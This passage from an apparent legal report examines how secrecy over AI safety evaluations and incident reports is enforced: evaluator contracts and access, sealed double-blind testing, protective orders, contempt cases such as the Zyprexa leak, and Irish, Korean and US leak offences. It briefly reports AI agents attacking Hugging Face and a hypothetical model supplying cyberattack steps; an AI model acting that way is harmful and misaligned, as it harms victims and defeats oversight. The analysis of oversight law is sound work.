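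The majority chose to take the profits because the ordinary remedies looked weak and this one required no estimate of the harm. The agency could not put a dollar figure on the harm, and a token award would not deter anyone. Punitive damages would have been uncertain, and seeking them might have forced the agency to reveal secrets at trial. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, objecting that neither a statute nor the contract provided for this remedy and that the government had not shown any loss of confidential information.

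The review clause in Snepp's contract resembles the advance-sight clauses that evaluators now sign. Under both, an author who skips the review breaks the promise, whatever the text contains. But the Court relied heavily on the special trust that the CIA had placed in Snepp and on the government's interest in protecting intelligence work, and a private developer would find it harder to invoke either. Snepp also had to hand over his royalties, but a nonprofit that posts a report free of charge has no profit to hand over. That remedy would matter more against an individual who sold a book about the developer.

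The House of Lords reached a similar result under English law in *Attorney General v Blake* (2000). It let the government take the royalties that a publisher still owed to George Blake, a former British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, even though the information in his book was no longer secret. The judges stressed that such an award for breach of contract was exceptional.

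### The threat of losing access

The developer can also penalise an evaluator by choosing a different one next time, which requires no proof, judge or public explanation. For an organisation whose work is studying unreleased models, being replaced may be worse than a lawsuit. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

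The clearest evidence that concern about future access affects what evaluators write comes from the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that, when drafting and editing, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. OpenAI did not have to threaten anyone. Evaluators who worry about future investigations may soften their current report for unselfish reasons.

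Access also determines what an evaluator can find and publish. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information. Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, pointed out in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. A developer that withholds information on such grounds has less need to redact the evaluator's findings later.

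Employees whom evaluators need to interview can also come under pressure. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Whichever account is right, employees who saw the dismissals may decide not to answer an evaluator's questions.

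Developers still have a serious case for strict terms. OpenAI's assessors can receive source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and secrets could pass between them without anyone being dishonest, because a researcher who learns at one company which experiment failed cannot forget it at the other. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave another reason when he defended the redactions in METR's report, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research could help others go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

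That argument justifies withholding methods and measurements. It gives much less support to a veto over conclusions, since "the monitoring missed this behaviour" need not tell a competitor how to train a model. It is harder to say whether the argument justifies OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models. A result could reveal the abilities of an unreleased product, but the ban as Transluce describes it also covers results that would not. The right to tell readers that a redaction mattered is a useful check, though it depends on the evaluator being willing to annoy the company. METR has used such a right more than once. In March 2026, it read the unredacted version of an Anthropic risk report and assessed, among other things, whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for the redactions (METR, 2026).

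Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to make evaluators less dependent on the developer's goodwill. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between industry and auditing, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. The public would get a summary or redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full text. An oversight body with government-approved standards could hold auditors to account, for instance by revoking their accreditation. Careless auditors would then risk more than losing a client, and a developer could not impose that further penalty by itself. They compare this with the controlled terms on which companies already open their files to financial auditors and potential buyers. Such terms will be hard to standardise while a few developers choose among a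 handful of evaluators.

### Tests that reveal less to each side

A developer can also rely less on promises by limiting what the evaluator can take away. Company laptops and supervised rooms are crude ways to do this. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a stricter non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly.

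Google DeepMind's double-blind test in 2026 used a more thorough method, a sealed computing environment. In a double-blind test, the evaluator does not see the model's weights and the developer does not see the questions. Such environments generally rely on processors that keep data encrypted while working on it, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Before either side sends anything, the hardware produces a signed record of the software it is running. Each side checks that record against the program they agreed on, and only then releases the key to its own encrypted material. The program runs the test and outputs only the agreed results, such as a score.

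Testing a sealed model with an agreed program on a secure processor protects both parties better than a contract can. The evaluator never holds the weights, so it cannot leak them, and the developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train its next model on them. Both still have to trust the processor's maker and the agreed program, because a flaw in the processor or the program could expose the weights or the questions. The evaluator also needs evidence that the sealed model is the one customers will use.

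The method works far better for a fixed set of questions than for an investigation. METR could not have learned from a score why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the researchers needed to read transcripts and question staff. If the program releases transcripts, the secrecy problem returns. The hardware also doesn't protect the result itself. Someone who knows that a model passed a dangerous threshold can simply say so, and whether the evaluator may publish that fact still depends on its contract.

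## When is a leak contempt of court?

Contempt of court means disobeying a court order or otherwise interfering with justice, and the court itself can punish it with prison. A court order sometimes binds people who never agreed to secrecy, whereas a developer that sues for breach of contract can usually win only money, and only from someone who signed. Without a court order, a leak is normally not contempt, and most AI safety reports never come before a judge.

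### From the order to the punishment

Suppose a company hit by the cyberattack in the running example sues the developer and asks for the confidential report. The judge will probably issue a protective order, which limits who may see the documents exchanged in a lawsuit and what they may do with them. The outside evaluator, now working as the victim's expert, then gives the report to a newspaper. The developer can ask the judge to hold the evaluator in contempt, but it must show that the order covered the report and that the evaluator knew of the order and broke it. American lawyers call it criminal contempt when the judge punishes the evaluator for the leak, and civil contempt when the judge tries to make the evaluator obey the order or compensate the developer for its loss.

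English law also distinguishes civil from criminal contempt, but defines them differently. Breaking a court order is usually civil contempt, and other interference with justice is criminal contempt. English judges require the criminal standard of proof for both because both can lead to prison.

| | Criminal contempt, US federal courts | Civil contempt, US federal courts | Either kind, England and Wales |
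|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | Clear and convincing evidence | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Usual sanctions | Fine or prison, with no maximum in the general contempt statute | Daily fines or jail until the person obeys; compensation and legal fees | Fine, seizure of assets, or up to two years in prison |
| Jury | Only for a sentence above six months or a very large fine | No | No |

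Daily fines work well on someone who refuses to hand something over. They do less about a leak, because people who have read the material will still know what it said even if the leaker returns the copies. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that judges should not find civil contempt where there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred the conduct. But in American courts, a person who understands an order and thinks it is wrong must normally obey it while asking for a change, and generally cannot break it first and then challenge it as a defence to criminal contempt.

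The punishment can be severe. Troy Ellerman, a defence lawyer in a prosecution over steroids supplied to athletes, let a San Francisco Chronicle reporter read secret grand jury testimony. In 2007 he pleaded guilty to criminal contempt, obstruction of justice and filing a false declaration, and was sentenced to two and a half years in prison. He had also lied to the court about the leak and tried to blame the government for it, so it is unclear what sentence he would have received for the leak alone.

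American judges often choose a milder sanction than contempt under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers disobedience in discovery. Data Protection Report's *Protective order violations lead to sanctions in Uber MDL litigation* (2026) describes a typical case. Bret Stanley, a lawyer for passengers suing Uber over sexual assaults, copied the names of internal policies that Uber had marked confidential into document requests in other lawsuits. In August 2025 the court gave him three days to notify everyone who had received the names, and told him to retrieve or destroy the copies. He missed the deadline, and his co-counsel filed the same material in a public court record, where it stayed for about 13 days.

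In February 2026 Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros ordered Stanley to pay $30,000 towards Uber's legal fees. Uber had asked for more than $168,000 but had shown no actual harm, and she accepted that Stanley sincerely, though unreasonably, believed he had complied. She also ordered him to pay Uber's fees for a second motion, which concerned his search of the confidential files for evidence to use in another client's case. A fee award of that size would worry a small research group more than a well-funded one, which could treat it as a publishing expense.

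### AI evidence under protective orders

Copyright lawsuits have already put a great deal of AI companies' confidential data under protective orders. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that OpenAI had to give a group of authors a complete training dataset, although it argued that this would expose the data on a less secure system. In the lawsuit brought by The New York Times and others, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. She found that it had not explained how its users' privacy was at risk given the protective order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her ruling in January 2026, citing the protective order, the smaller sample and the removal of personal details as safeguards (Lee, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*,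 2026).

A protective order also helps the other side get documents. If judges stopped enforcing these orders, developers would have a better argument for refusing to hand over reports.

Judges settle the details of a protective order when the parties cannot agree. When authors sued Meta, the company wanted to require consent from the side that had marked a document confidential before anyone showed it to a witness. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Order* rejected this as an unreasonable burden. Boehning and Toal (2026), in *Court Extends Protective Order's AI Restrictions to All Discovery Materials*, note that orders increasingly restrict putting discovery material into public AI tools, because the lawyers may be unable to get it back.

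The clearest allegation that lawyers breached a protective order in an AI case comes from music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics. The order lets the lawyers use confidential material only for that litigation. In late 2025 Anthropic suspected that the publishers' law firm, Oppenheim + Zebrak, was using the material to prepare further lawsuits. Anthropic's *Defendant's Reply in Support of Motion for Clarification of Protective Order* (2025) also accused the firm of drawing on confidential evidence from book authors' separate case against the company.

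The publishers denied any breach. Anthropic said they believed they could consult the documents while preparing a new case, as long as the new complaint did not disclose or rely on them. Anthropic admitted that it could not point to a specific violation, but said this was because the publishers' law firm had refused to answer its questions. It wanted the firm's lead lawyer to swear that nobody had misused the documents. Otherwise, it wanted the firm to destroy any work based on them, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic seeks clarification and order requiring Matthew Oppenheim to declare* (2025).

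Both sides had a point. In 1993 a federal appeals court refused to read another protective order so literally that lawyers would need "total amnesia" after every case. But searching confidential files for evidence to support a new lawsuit goes well beyond remembering what they contain. This matters for safety because a lawyer in a copyright case might come across evidence that a model had helped an attacker. On Anthropic's reading, the lawyer could not use that evidence to build a case for the victim without first asking the judge to change the order.

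Some sanctions disputes in these cases are not about leaks. In July 2026 The New York Times and other publishers accused OpenAI of withholding evidence, according to TheWrap's *NY Times and Other Publishers Accuse OpenAI of Obstructing Evidence, Seek Sanctions*. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied violating a preservation order.

In England, court rules automatically forbid a party to use the other side's documents outside the lawsuit, even without a protective order, and breaking that rule is contempt. In 1982 the House of Lords upheld a contempt finding against Harriet Harman, then a solicitor for a civil liberties group, for showing a journalist prison documents that lawyers had already read aloud in open court. The government later changed the rule, and the ban now usually ends once someone reads the document out at a public hearing.

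### Orders from inquiries and agencies

A safety report can also come under a secrecy order without anyone suing. If British ministers set up a statutory inquiry into an AI incident, its chair could issue a restriction order under section 19 of the Inquiries Act 2005, limiting the disclosure of evidence given to the inquiry. Ministers can impose the same limits by notice. Whoever imposes the restriction must consider whether it would leave public concern unanswered and what harm disclosure could do, including by revealing commercially sensitive information. The Undercover Policing Inquiry, which examines officers who infiltrated political groups, has used such orders to keep many former officers' names secret.

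The inquiry cannot punish a breach of these restrictions itself. Under section 36 the chair, or the minister once the inquiry has ended, certifies the matter to the High Court, or to the Court of Session in Scotland. That court can then act as if the breach had happened in its own proceedings. The chair can also go to court over a threatened breach, so the power can sometimes be used before publication.

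Some regulators likewise need a court to enforce their orders. The US National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers, cannot jail or fine a company for ignoring its orders. It must ask a federal appeals court to enforce them, and disobeying the court's judgment is contempt. Congress could give an AI regulator a similar power to order an auditor or a second agency to keep an incident report secret. But a leak that happened before a court issued its own order would break only the regulator's order, and the court could not punish it as contempt.

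### The Zyprexa documents

The best-known American leak of safety documents from a lawsuit involved Zyprexa, Eli Lilly's treatment for schizophrenia. Plaintiffs in about 30,000 lawsuits accused the company of giving inadequate warnings that the drug could cause obesity and diabetes. In 2004 the federal court in Brooklyn issued a protective order that both sides had agreed to. It let a party mark documents confidential, and experts had to sign a promise to obey the order before they could read those documents.

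Dr David Egilman, an expert for the plaintiffs, first signed a version after adding the words "unless release is needed to protect public health", but the law firm that hired him rejected it. In November 2006 he signed a version with a narrower exception, for conflicts with his other sworn statements, and he eventually received about half a million documents.

Egilman was already talking to Alex Berenson, a New York Times reporter who knew about the order. The order let a signatory respond to a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, but only after giving Lilly notice and a reasonable chance to object. Berenson pointed Egilman to James Gottstein, an Alaskan lawyer and campaigner for psychiatric patients' rights. Gottstein joined an unrelated guardianship case, though he had no evidence that Zyprexa was relevant to it, and obtained a subpoena for documents on 15 drugs. Egilman sent a copy of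 the subpoena to Lilly's general counsel. Gottstein then obtained a second subpoena with an earlier deadline, and neither man told Lilly about it. The documents began to arrive on 12 December, Gottstein sent them on to others, and the Times published its first article on 17 December.

In his *Memorandum, Final Judgment, Order & Injunction* of 13 February 2007, Judge Jack Weinstein wrote that the three men had "conspired to obtain and publish documents in knowing violation of a court order". He ordered Egilman, Gottstein and six people who had received copies to return them and stop distributing them. He called Berenson's conduct reprehensible but left him out of the order because Lilly had not asked for one against him. Lilly did not seek an order against the newspaper either.

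A preliminary order in January had barred several websites from posting the documents, and none had broken it, but Weinstein left the websites out of the final order. He reasoned that restraining five sites among millions would hardly reduce the risk to Lilly, and that courts should be slow to restrict speech on the internet. He acknowledged that other sites might still have the files.

Weinstein stressed that this was "not a contempt proceeding", because he was preventing further harm and had not yet considered punishment, so Egilman could still face contempt proceedings. In September 2007 Egilman admitted breaking the protective order and agreed to pay Lilly $100,000, which the company said it would donate to charity. In return, Lilly agreed not to seek criminal or civil penalties, according to Eli Lilly (2007). Egilman also stated that he had released a selective set of documents. MM+M's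 *Zyprexa info leak doctor to pay Lilly $100,000* quotes a declaration in which he wrote that he had known "there was another side to the Zyprexa story". Because of the settlement, no court had to decide whether a concern for public health could have excused him.

Gottstein appealed, arguing that he had never signed the protective order. Writing for a unanimous court in *Eli Lilly & Co. v. James B. Gottstein*, Cudahy (2010) rejected this argument because someone outside the order can face an injunction for helping a signatory break it. The judges also agreed that the subpoenas were a sham, since the subpoenas probably had no legal force in Massachusetts, where Egilman lived, and Gottstein had passed the documents on without reviewing them. In *Statement of Jim Gottstein Regarding 2nd Circuit Decision on the Zyprexa Papers*, Gottstein (2010) maintained that he had acted properly but said he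 understood why the courts disagreed.

The documents had public value. One of the Times articles reported that Lilly had promoted Zyprexa for unapproved uses. In January 2009 the company agreed to plead guilty to such promotion, admitting that it had marketed the drug as a treatment for dementia in elderly people. It accepted a $515 million criminal fine and forfeited another $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2009). Federal prosecutors had begun to examine Lilly's marketing in 2004, so the plea does not prove that the leak was necessary.

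Weinstein mainly criticized the three for not asking him to release the documents. Under the order, anyone could challenge a confidentiality stamp, and Lilly would then have had to justify it. FindLaw's *A New York Times Reporter's First Amendment Civil Disobedience Claim* made the same criticism of Berenson. But Lilly had 20 days to reply to a challenge and 45 to bring the matter to court, and the challenger had to identify each disputed document by its exact page numbers. Egilman could have done that, but a reporter who had never seen the files could only have asked the judge to change the order as a whole.

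### Leaks that no order reaches

Of the five possible leakers in the running example, a protective order would normally bind only the evaluator, and only if the evaluator had received the report as an expert in the lawsuit. These orders generally restrict the side that receives documents, so they do not cover an employee who copies the report from the developer's own files. Nor would an order normally bind the regulator's official or the second agency's official, because they got their copies through official channels. The journalist would risk contempt by helping the evaluator evade the order, but the risk would be much lower if the journalist had only opened an envelope containing the report. H.R. 9477 would further reduce the role of contempt, because reports it kept out of discovery would rarely come under a protective order.

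Another weakness is that a court order can come after the material is already public. In a lawsuit against the federal government, two academic associations posted videos of witnesses' pre-trial testimony on YouTube and their own websites. The government objected, citing reports of harassment and threats against the witnesses and their families. On 13 March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) ordered the associations to take the videos down, and they did. The government sought a protective order to stop them from reposting the recordings only after that. Anyone who disobeyed the March order would risk contempt, but people had already watched the videos.

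A court also needs power over the person or their property. A judge in New York can jail a researcher who lives there, but can do little to a website operator who lives abroad and has no American assets. And someone has to start the case. Federal judges can open a criminal contempt case themselves, but they must normally ask government lawyers to prosecute it, and must appoint another lawyer if the government declines. The developer may prefer not to pursue the leak, because a hearing might require it to explain what the report contains.

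### Secrecy that suits both sides

Judges rarely inspect each document before it becomes confidential, because the parties have usually agreed to label documents themselves. According to a brief by Egilman's lawyers (Egilman, 2007), Lilly had designated all of the millions of documents it produced as confidential. Plaintiffs have little reason to object. FindLaw's article argued that they lose nothing by agreeing to secrecy and the defendant will pay for it, so they may settle for more money than their injuries justify while the public learns less. A company that suffered an AI break-in could make the same bargain with the developer, whose other customers would not learn what had happened.

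AI companies and their opponents have both asked courts to seal too much. In the book authors' case against Anthropic, "an epidemic of oversealing plagued both sides", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026). The judge had rejected every pending request to seal court filings, then let the parties try again with narrower redactions. Papers about discovery disputes are easier to keep secret. van Keulen (2025), the magistrate judge in the music publishers' case, described how a New York court had sealed such papers in a lawsuit against OpenAI. That court did so because the presumption of public access was low, the parties had labelled the material confidential and companies normally keep such information private.

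Court orders can also frighten people they do not bind. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, represented an anonymous user of one of the websites in the Zyprexa case. It told the court that Lilly's lawyers were citing the judge's orders when they demanded that people take material down. It asked the judge to state that the orders did not restrain outsiders acting independently.

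### Punishment without a jury

A judge may decide the penalty for defying their own order, and American law does not require a jury for a sentence of six months or less. The argument for this is that a lawsuit cannot stop for a full trial each time someone ignores an instruction. The prosecution of Steven Donziger shows the drawback. He had won a huge judgment against the oil company Chevron in Ecuador, and a New York judge charged him with criminal contempt for disobeying orders, including one to surrender his electronic devices. Federal prosecutors declined the case, so the judge appointed private lawyers to bring it. In 2021 a second judge convicted him without a jury and sentenced him to the full six months, after he had spent more than two years confined to his home.

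An evaluator who leaked a safety report could go through the same process. A jury might sympathise with someone who had warned the public, but a judge is more likely to focus on whether the evaluator broke the order.

### The English rule on strangers to an order

In England, a journalist who acts independently of the people bound by a secrecy order can still be in contempt. In 1986 the government obtained temporary injunctions to stop the Guardian and the Observer from reporting the allegations of Peter Wright, a former officer of the security service MI5, until a trial could decide whether they should remain secret. The Sunday Times, which was not a party to that case or bound by the injunctions, printed extracts from Wright's book, *Spycatcher*, in July 1987. The House of Lords held in *Attorney General v Times Newspapers* (1992) that this was contempt, because the newspaper had knowingly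 destroyed the confidentiality that the court was trying to preserve until trial. A judge had earlier fined the paper £50,000, but the Court of Appeal had cancelled the fine.

This rule goes further than the American one. The Zyprexa appeal ruling relied on Gottstein's cooperation with Egilman, and Cudahy's opinion treated an injunction as binding outsiders only if they helped someone it bound. Under the English rule, a journalist who received the AI report from a stranger could be in contempt for publishing it, without any such cooperation, if the journalist knew that an injunction against someone else was meant to keep it secret until trial and intended to defeat that purpose. An American journalist would also have strong constitutional protection against an order not to publish. The English rule protects temporary orders that preserve the situation until a dispute is decided, and an English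 court later refused to extend it to ordinary final injunctions. But a temporary order can last for years, and a warning about an AI model may be useful for only a few weeks.

### Contempt of a legislature

A company that refuses to give information to a legislature may also be in contempt, but legislatures usually use this power to force disclosure. In the United States, refusing a valid demand from a congressional committee for testimony or documents is a crime punishable by one to twelve months in jail. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, former advisers to President Trump, each served four months in 2024 for defying a House committee. In Britain, the House of Commons found the government in contempt in December 2018 for withholding legal advice on Brexit, and the government published the advice the next day. Courts can also force disclosure, for example by ordering the release of evidence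 from an accident investigation.

When Egilman amended his promise of secrecy, he told the law firm that he wanted to be free to testify about Zyprexa if Congress or the drug regulator demanded it. The firm's lawyer believed the protective order allowed that anyway. A Senate aide who had received the leaked documents never returned them, and Weinstein did not include her in his order, partly out of respect for another branch of government. An evaluator who holds an AI company's secrets under a protective order may do better to ask a committee for a subpoena than to call a reporter, but would need to check the order's notice rules first.

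Legislatures sometimes use contempt to protect their own secrets. In 1976 a House committee investigated how Daniel Schorr, a CBS reporter, had obtained a secret House report on the intelligence agencies. He refused to name his source, but the committee decided against contempt proceedings. Under the Senate's rules, staff who disclose its confidential business can be dismissed and punished for contempt, and senators can be expelled. Those rules might cover a Senate aide who leaked an AI incident report passed to congressional leaders under H.R. 9477, if the report counted as the Senate's confidential business.

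## Which leaks are crimes?

An official who leaks a safety report can commit a crime even if no judge has ordered secrecy and the official never signed a promise to keep it. This requires a listed offence, meaning one whose text specifies who is bound, what information is covered and what conduct is forbidden. Ireland and South Korea have put these offences into their AI laws, while the United States relies on older statutes that protect business information held by the federal government. The offences in all three countries mainly cover officials and the people they hire, so the engineer who wrote the report could probably give it to a newspaper without committing any of them.

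### Ireland's offences for AI regulators

Ireland's new offences are in the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (Oireachtas, 2026), which became law on 21 July. The EU's AI Act already applied directly in Ireland, and the Irish Act provides the bodies and penalties to enforce it. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026) explains that existing regulators will each supervise AI in their own field, and a new body, Oifig IS na hÉireann (the AI Office of Ireland), will coordinate them. The Bill went through in about a month. When that paper described it on 23 June, the committee that had held hearings on an earlier outline had not yet published its findings.

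A minister decides by order when each part of the Act takes effect, and the dates may differ. An offence applies only to leaks that happen after it takes effect.

Regulators that receive notice of a serious AI incident must send the Office a copy, so at least two bodies will usually hold each report. The Act has a separate offence for each group of people likely to see a report.

- **Section 36** binds the Office's board, committees, chief executive and staff. It also binds the Office's consultants, advisers and other service providers, and their employees.
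- **Section 64** does the same for the staff and advisers of the regulators.
- **Section 98** binds adjudicators, who decide whether a company has broken the EU's rules and how large its fine should be.

Each section covers confidential information that the person obtained while doing the job, so an official who resigns and then leaks it to a reporter is still liable.

Most of the exceptions are the same in all three sections. Officials may disclose information as part of their work, where the law requires or permits it, or in a protected disclosure under Ireland's whistleblowing law. They may also go to the police if they think the information may relate to a crime of any kind, even if they turn out to be wrong. Staff of the Office may also share information with public authorities in Ireland or abroad so that they can work together.

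The exceptions for adjudicators allow them to disclose confidential information to "a party concerned", or with that party's authorisation. Read literally, this would let one side of a case consent to the release of the other side's secrets.

Two kinds of information count as confidential. The first is commercially sensitive information that somebody submitted to the regulator for its work. The Act does not define "commercially sensitive", but the phrase is probably wider than "trade secret" and could cover a merely embarrassing finding if customers might leave because of it.

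The other kind is anything the Office or a regulator has "expressed" to be confidential, whether one document or a whole class. A regulator could declare every incident report confidential in a single sentence. It would not have to show that disclosure would do harm, set an end date or review the decision later. The power matters most for a regulator's own work, such as a test that its staff ran on a model, because nobody submitted those results. Adjudicators must also respect the regulator's declarations, even though that regulator's officers investigated the case. American whistleblower law gives less weight to secrecy that agencies create for themselves, as the Supreme Court showed in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015).

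None of the three sections mentions intention or knowledge, but section 122 gives the accused a defence of having made "all reasonable efforts" to comply. If an official left a database of incident reports open to the internet, as METR's faulty tool did with METR's own data, a court would first have to decide whether that counts as disclosure. If it does, the official would have to show that the precautions were reasonable.

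In the higher courts, the maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine of €250,000, or both. A lower court can impose up to 12 months in prison and a fine of up to €5,000. The court must normally order a convicted person to pay the regulator's investigation and prosecution costs, including staff pay, which could easily exceed the lower court's fine.

Regulators can bring lower-court cases themselves, so the body that employed the leaker may also be the prosecutor. The Act doesn't give the Office this power. Lower-court cases must start within 12 months of the alleged leak, which is twice the usual period in Ireland but still short if nobody knows who the leaker is.

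### Other people the Irish Act can punish

Section 54 makes it a crime to breach the general confidentiality rule in Article 78 of the EU AI Act without reasonable excuse. The offence applies to regulators, their staff, people working under their supervision and "any other person involved in the application" of the EU's rules. That last phrase would cover a private body that certifies AI systems under those rules. It might also cover a developer's compliance manager, but it follows a list of officials, and a court would probably interpret it in light of that list.

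A regulator's official who leaked a report could face charges under section 54 or section 64. Both have the same maximum prison term, but section 54 has a lower maximum fine of €50,000 and a more flexible defence of "reasonable excuse". That defence could cover an official who warned a hospital about an attack before getting permission, even if none of the exceptions in section 64 applied.

When a regulator adopts a finding that a company broke the rules, it sends the company a notice. Section 104 prohibits the company from revealing the notice's contents or existence to anyone without the regulator's permission. The maximum penalty is the same as for an official who leaks. Accident-investigation laws contain similar rules for people who receive draft reports.

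The ban ends when the regulator publishes the written finding, but publication is optional and the Act sets no other end date. Read literally, section 104 would stop a company from showing the notice to its own lawyer, though the company has 28 working days to appeal to the High Court and could hardly do so without a lawyer. Section 104 lists no exceptions, so an employee who reported the notice as a whistleblower would have to rely on general whistleblowing law.

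Temporary silence has a purpose, because a fine does not take effect until the High Court confirms it and early publicity could harm a company that wins its appeal. But the company that section 104 protects from bad publicity is mostly the same one that can be punished under it. A rule barring the regulator from naming the company before the court rules would address the problem more directly.

Ireland's competition and consumer regulator has its own procedure, with broader rules. "A person who receives a final report" from one of its AI investigations may not disclose it without permission. This wording could cover anyone holding a copy, including a journalist who got it from a source. In context it probably means people to whom the regulator sent the report, and "reasonable excuse" is again a defence. A newspaper's lawyer would still have to take the rule seriously, since the maximum sentence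 is five years.

Staff at the Central Bank of Ireland are subject to the ban in section 64 when they supervise AI in finance, but the part of the Act that contains the penalties does not apply to the Bank. The Bank instead has its own secrecy rule in the Central Bank Act 1942, which the new Act adjusts so that staff may disclose information for AI supervision.

The Oireachtas also excluded most of the Office's records from the freedom of information law, except those on general administration. An Irish reporter therefore cannot request the Office's copy of an incident report, and an official who leaks one may go to prison. The three American state laws also block such requests, but they do not threaten officials with prison for leaking.

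### South Korea's shorter rule

South Korea's AI law makes some leaks a crime, according to *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), a summary published in Vietnam by the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal. Anyone who discloses secrets learned in performing duties under the law, or uses them for purposes other than those duties, faces up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won. DataGuidance, a legal information service, converted the fine to about $20,900 in late 2024. The law took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after its enactment, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

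Korea's ban on misuse covers conduct that the Irish sections do not. An Irish official who read that a regulator was about to find against a company, and sold shares in it, would not have disclosed anything, so the case would fall under insider-dealing law instead. In Korea the secrecy offence could apply as well.

It is less clear who owes the duty. The summary's wording would cover ministry officials who handle developers' safety filings and members of the presidential AI council. If the offence applies only to the council, most of the people who read those filings would fall outside it. The table of contents from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists an article that treats certain people as public officials when courts apply criminal penalties. Korean statutes commonly use such clauses for private experts on government committees and for organisations doing delegated work. An evaluator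 hired by the government might be liable on that basis, but one hired by the developer probably would not be.

Companies face smaller sanctions than leakers do. A civil servant who leaked a safety filing could go to prison, while Korea's AI Framework Act caps administrative fines at 30 million won (about $20,000). Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for these fines: failing to notify users, failing to appoint a local representative and ignoring an order to correct a violation.

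### What American officials may not reveal

The main risk of prosecution for a federal official who leaked an AI incident report would come from the Trade Secrets Act. The Act protects information about a company's "processes, operations, style of work" and finances, as well as its trade secrets. It is a crime for an official to reveal such information without legal authority if it came from the official's work or from a report filed with the agency. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine, and a convicted official must also lose their job.

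In the running example, the regulator's official might reveal only that the model gave working steps for a cyberattack. A prosecutor could argue that this concerns the developer's operations. The defence would reply that a model's answers to a customer are not how the company operates, and courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The prompts and internal test methods would fit much more easily within "processes".

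The official must also have known that the information was confidential, according to a federal appeals court in *United States v. Wallington* (1989). The court upheld the conviction of a customs officer who had run background checks for a friend.

The Trade Secrets Act has several gaps that matter for AI. It binds officers and employees of the United States but generally not contractors, although agencies rely heavily on outside experts to test models. It covers a private company's employee on a formal exchange posting to an agency, but generally not a colleague who does the same work under a contract. The Act also refers to someone "being" an official, so a person who leaks after leaving office could argue that it no longer applies to them. The Irish wording rules out that argument. Developers cannot sue under the Act either, because the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* that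 it gives companies no private right of action. The government therefore decides whether to enforce it.

It does not cover state officials either, and the reports required by the California, New York and Illinois laws go to state offices. State criminal law varies. California, for example, makes it a misdemeanour for a public official to disclose confidential information for money. An employee of the Office of Emergency Services would commit that offence by selling an incident report to a rival developer, but not by giving it to a newspaper out of conscience.

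The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 is a closer model for AI incident reports. It encourages companies to tell the government about weaknesses in systems such as power grids. It shields what they submit from public-records requests, including requests for copies held by state governments, and limits the use of that information in civil lawsuits. H.R. 9477 would give AI incident reports much the same protections. But the 2002 law also makes it a crime, now under section 673 of title 6 of the US Code, for a federal employee to knowingly disclose protected information without authority, even if the information is not a trade secret. An employee who does so faces up to a year in prison and must lose their job.

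Section 673 would seldom apply to the AI reports, because it protects information that companies submit voluntarily with a written request for protection, not reports that a statute requires. If a developer voluntarily warned the agency that defends government networks and requested protection in the proper form, leaking that warning could be a crime. Section 673 could then apply to the second agency's official in the running example, but not to the regulator's official who leaked the compulsory report on the same attack.

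### Why prosecutors could not treat a leak as theft

Prosecutors sometimes try to fill gaps in secrecy law with general offences such as fraud and theft. In *United States v. Blaszczak* they used both to prosecute a leak from the agency that runs Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people. Christopher Worrall, an official there, passed unpublished plans to David Blaszczak, a former colleague who had become a consultant. The plans included cuts to Medicare payments for radiotherapy and kidney dialysis. Blaszczak told a hedge fund, which bet that the shares of affected companies would fall. In 2018 a jury convicted the two men and two of the fund's staff of crimes including wire fraud and the conversion of government property.

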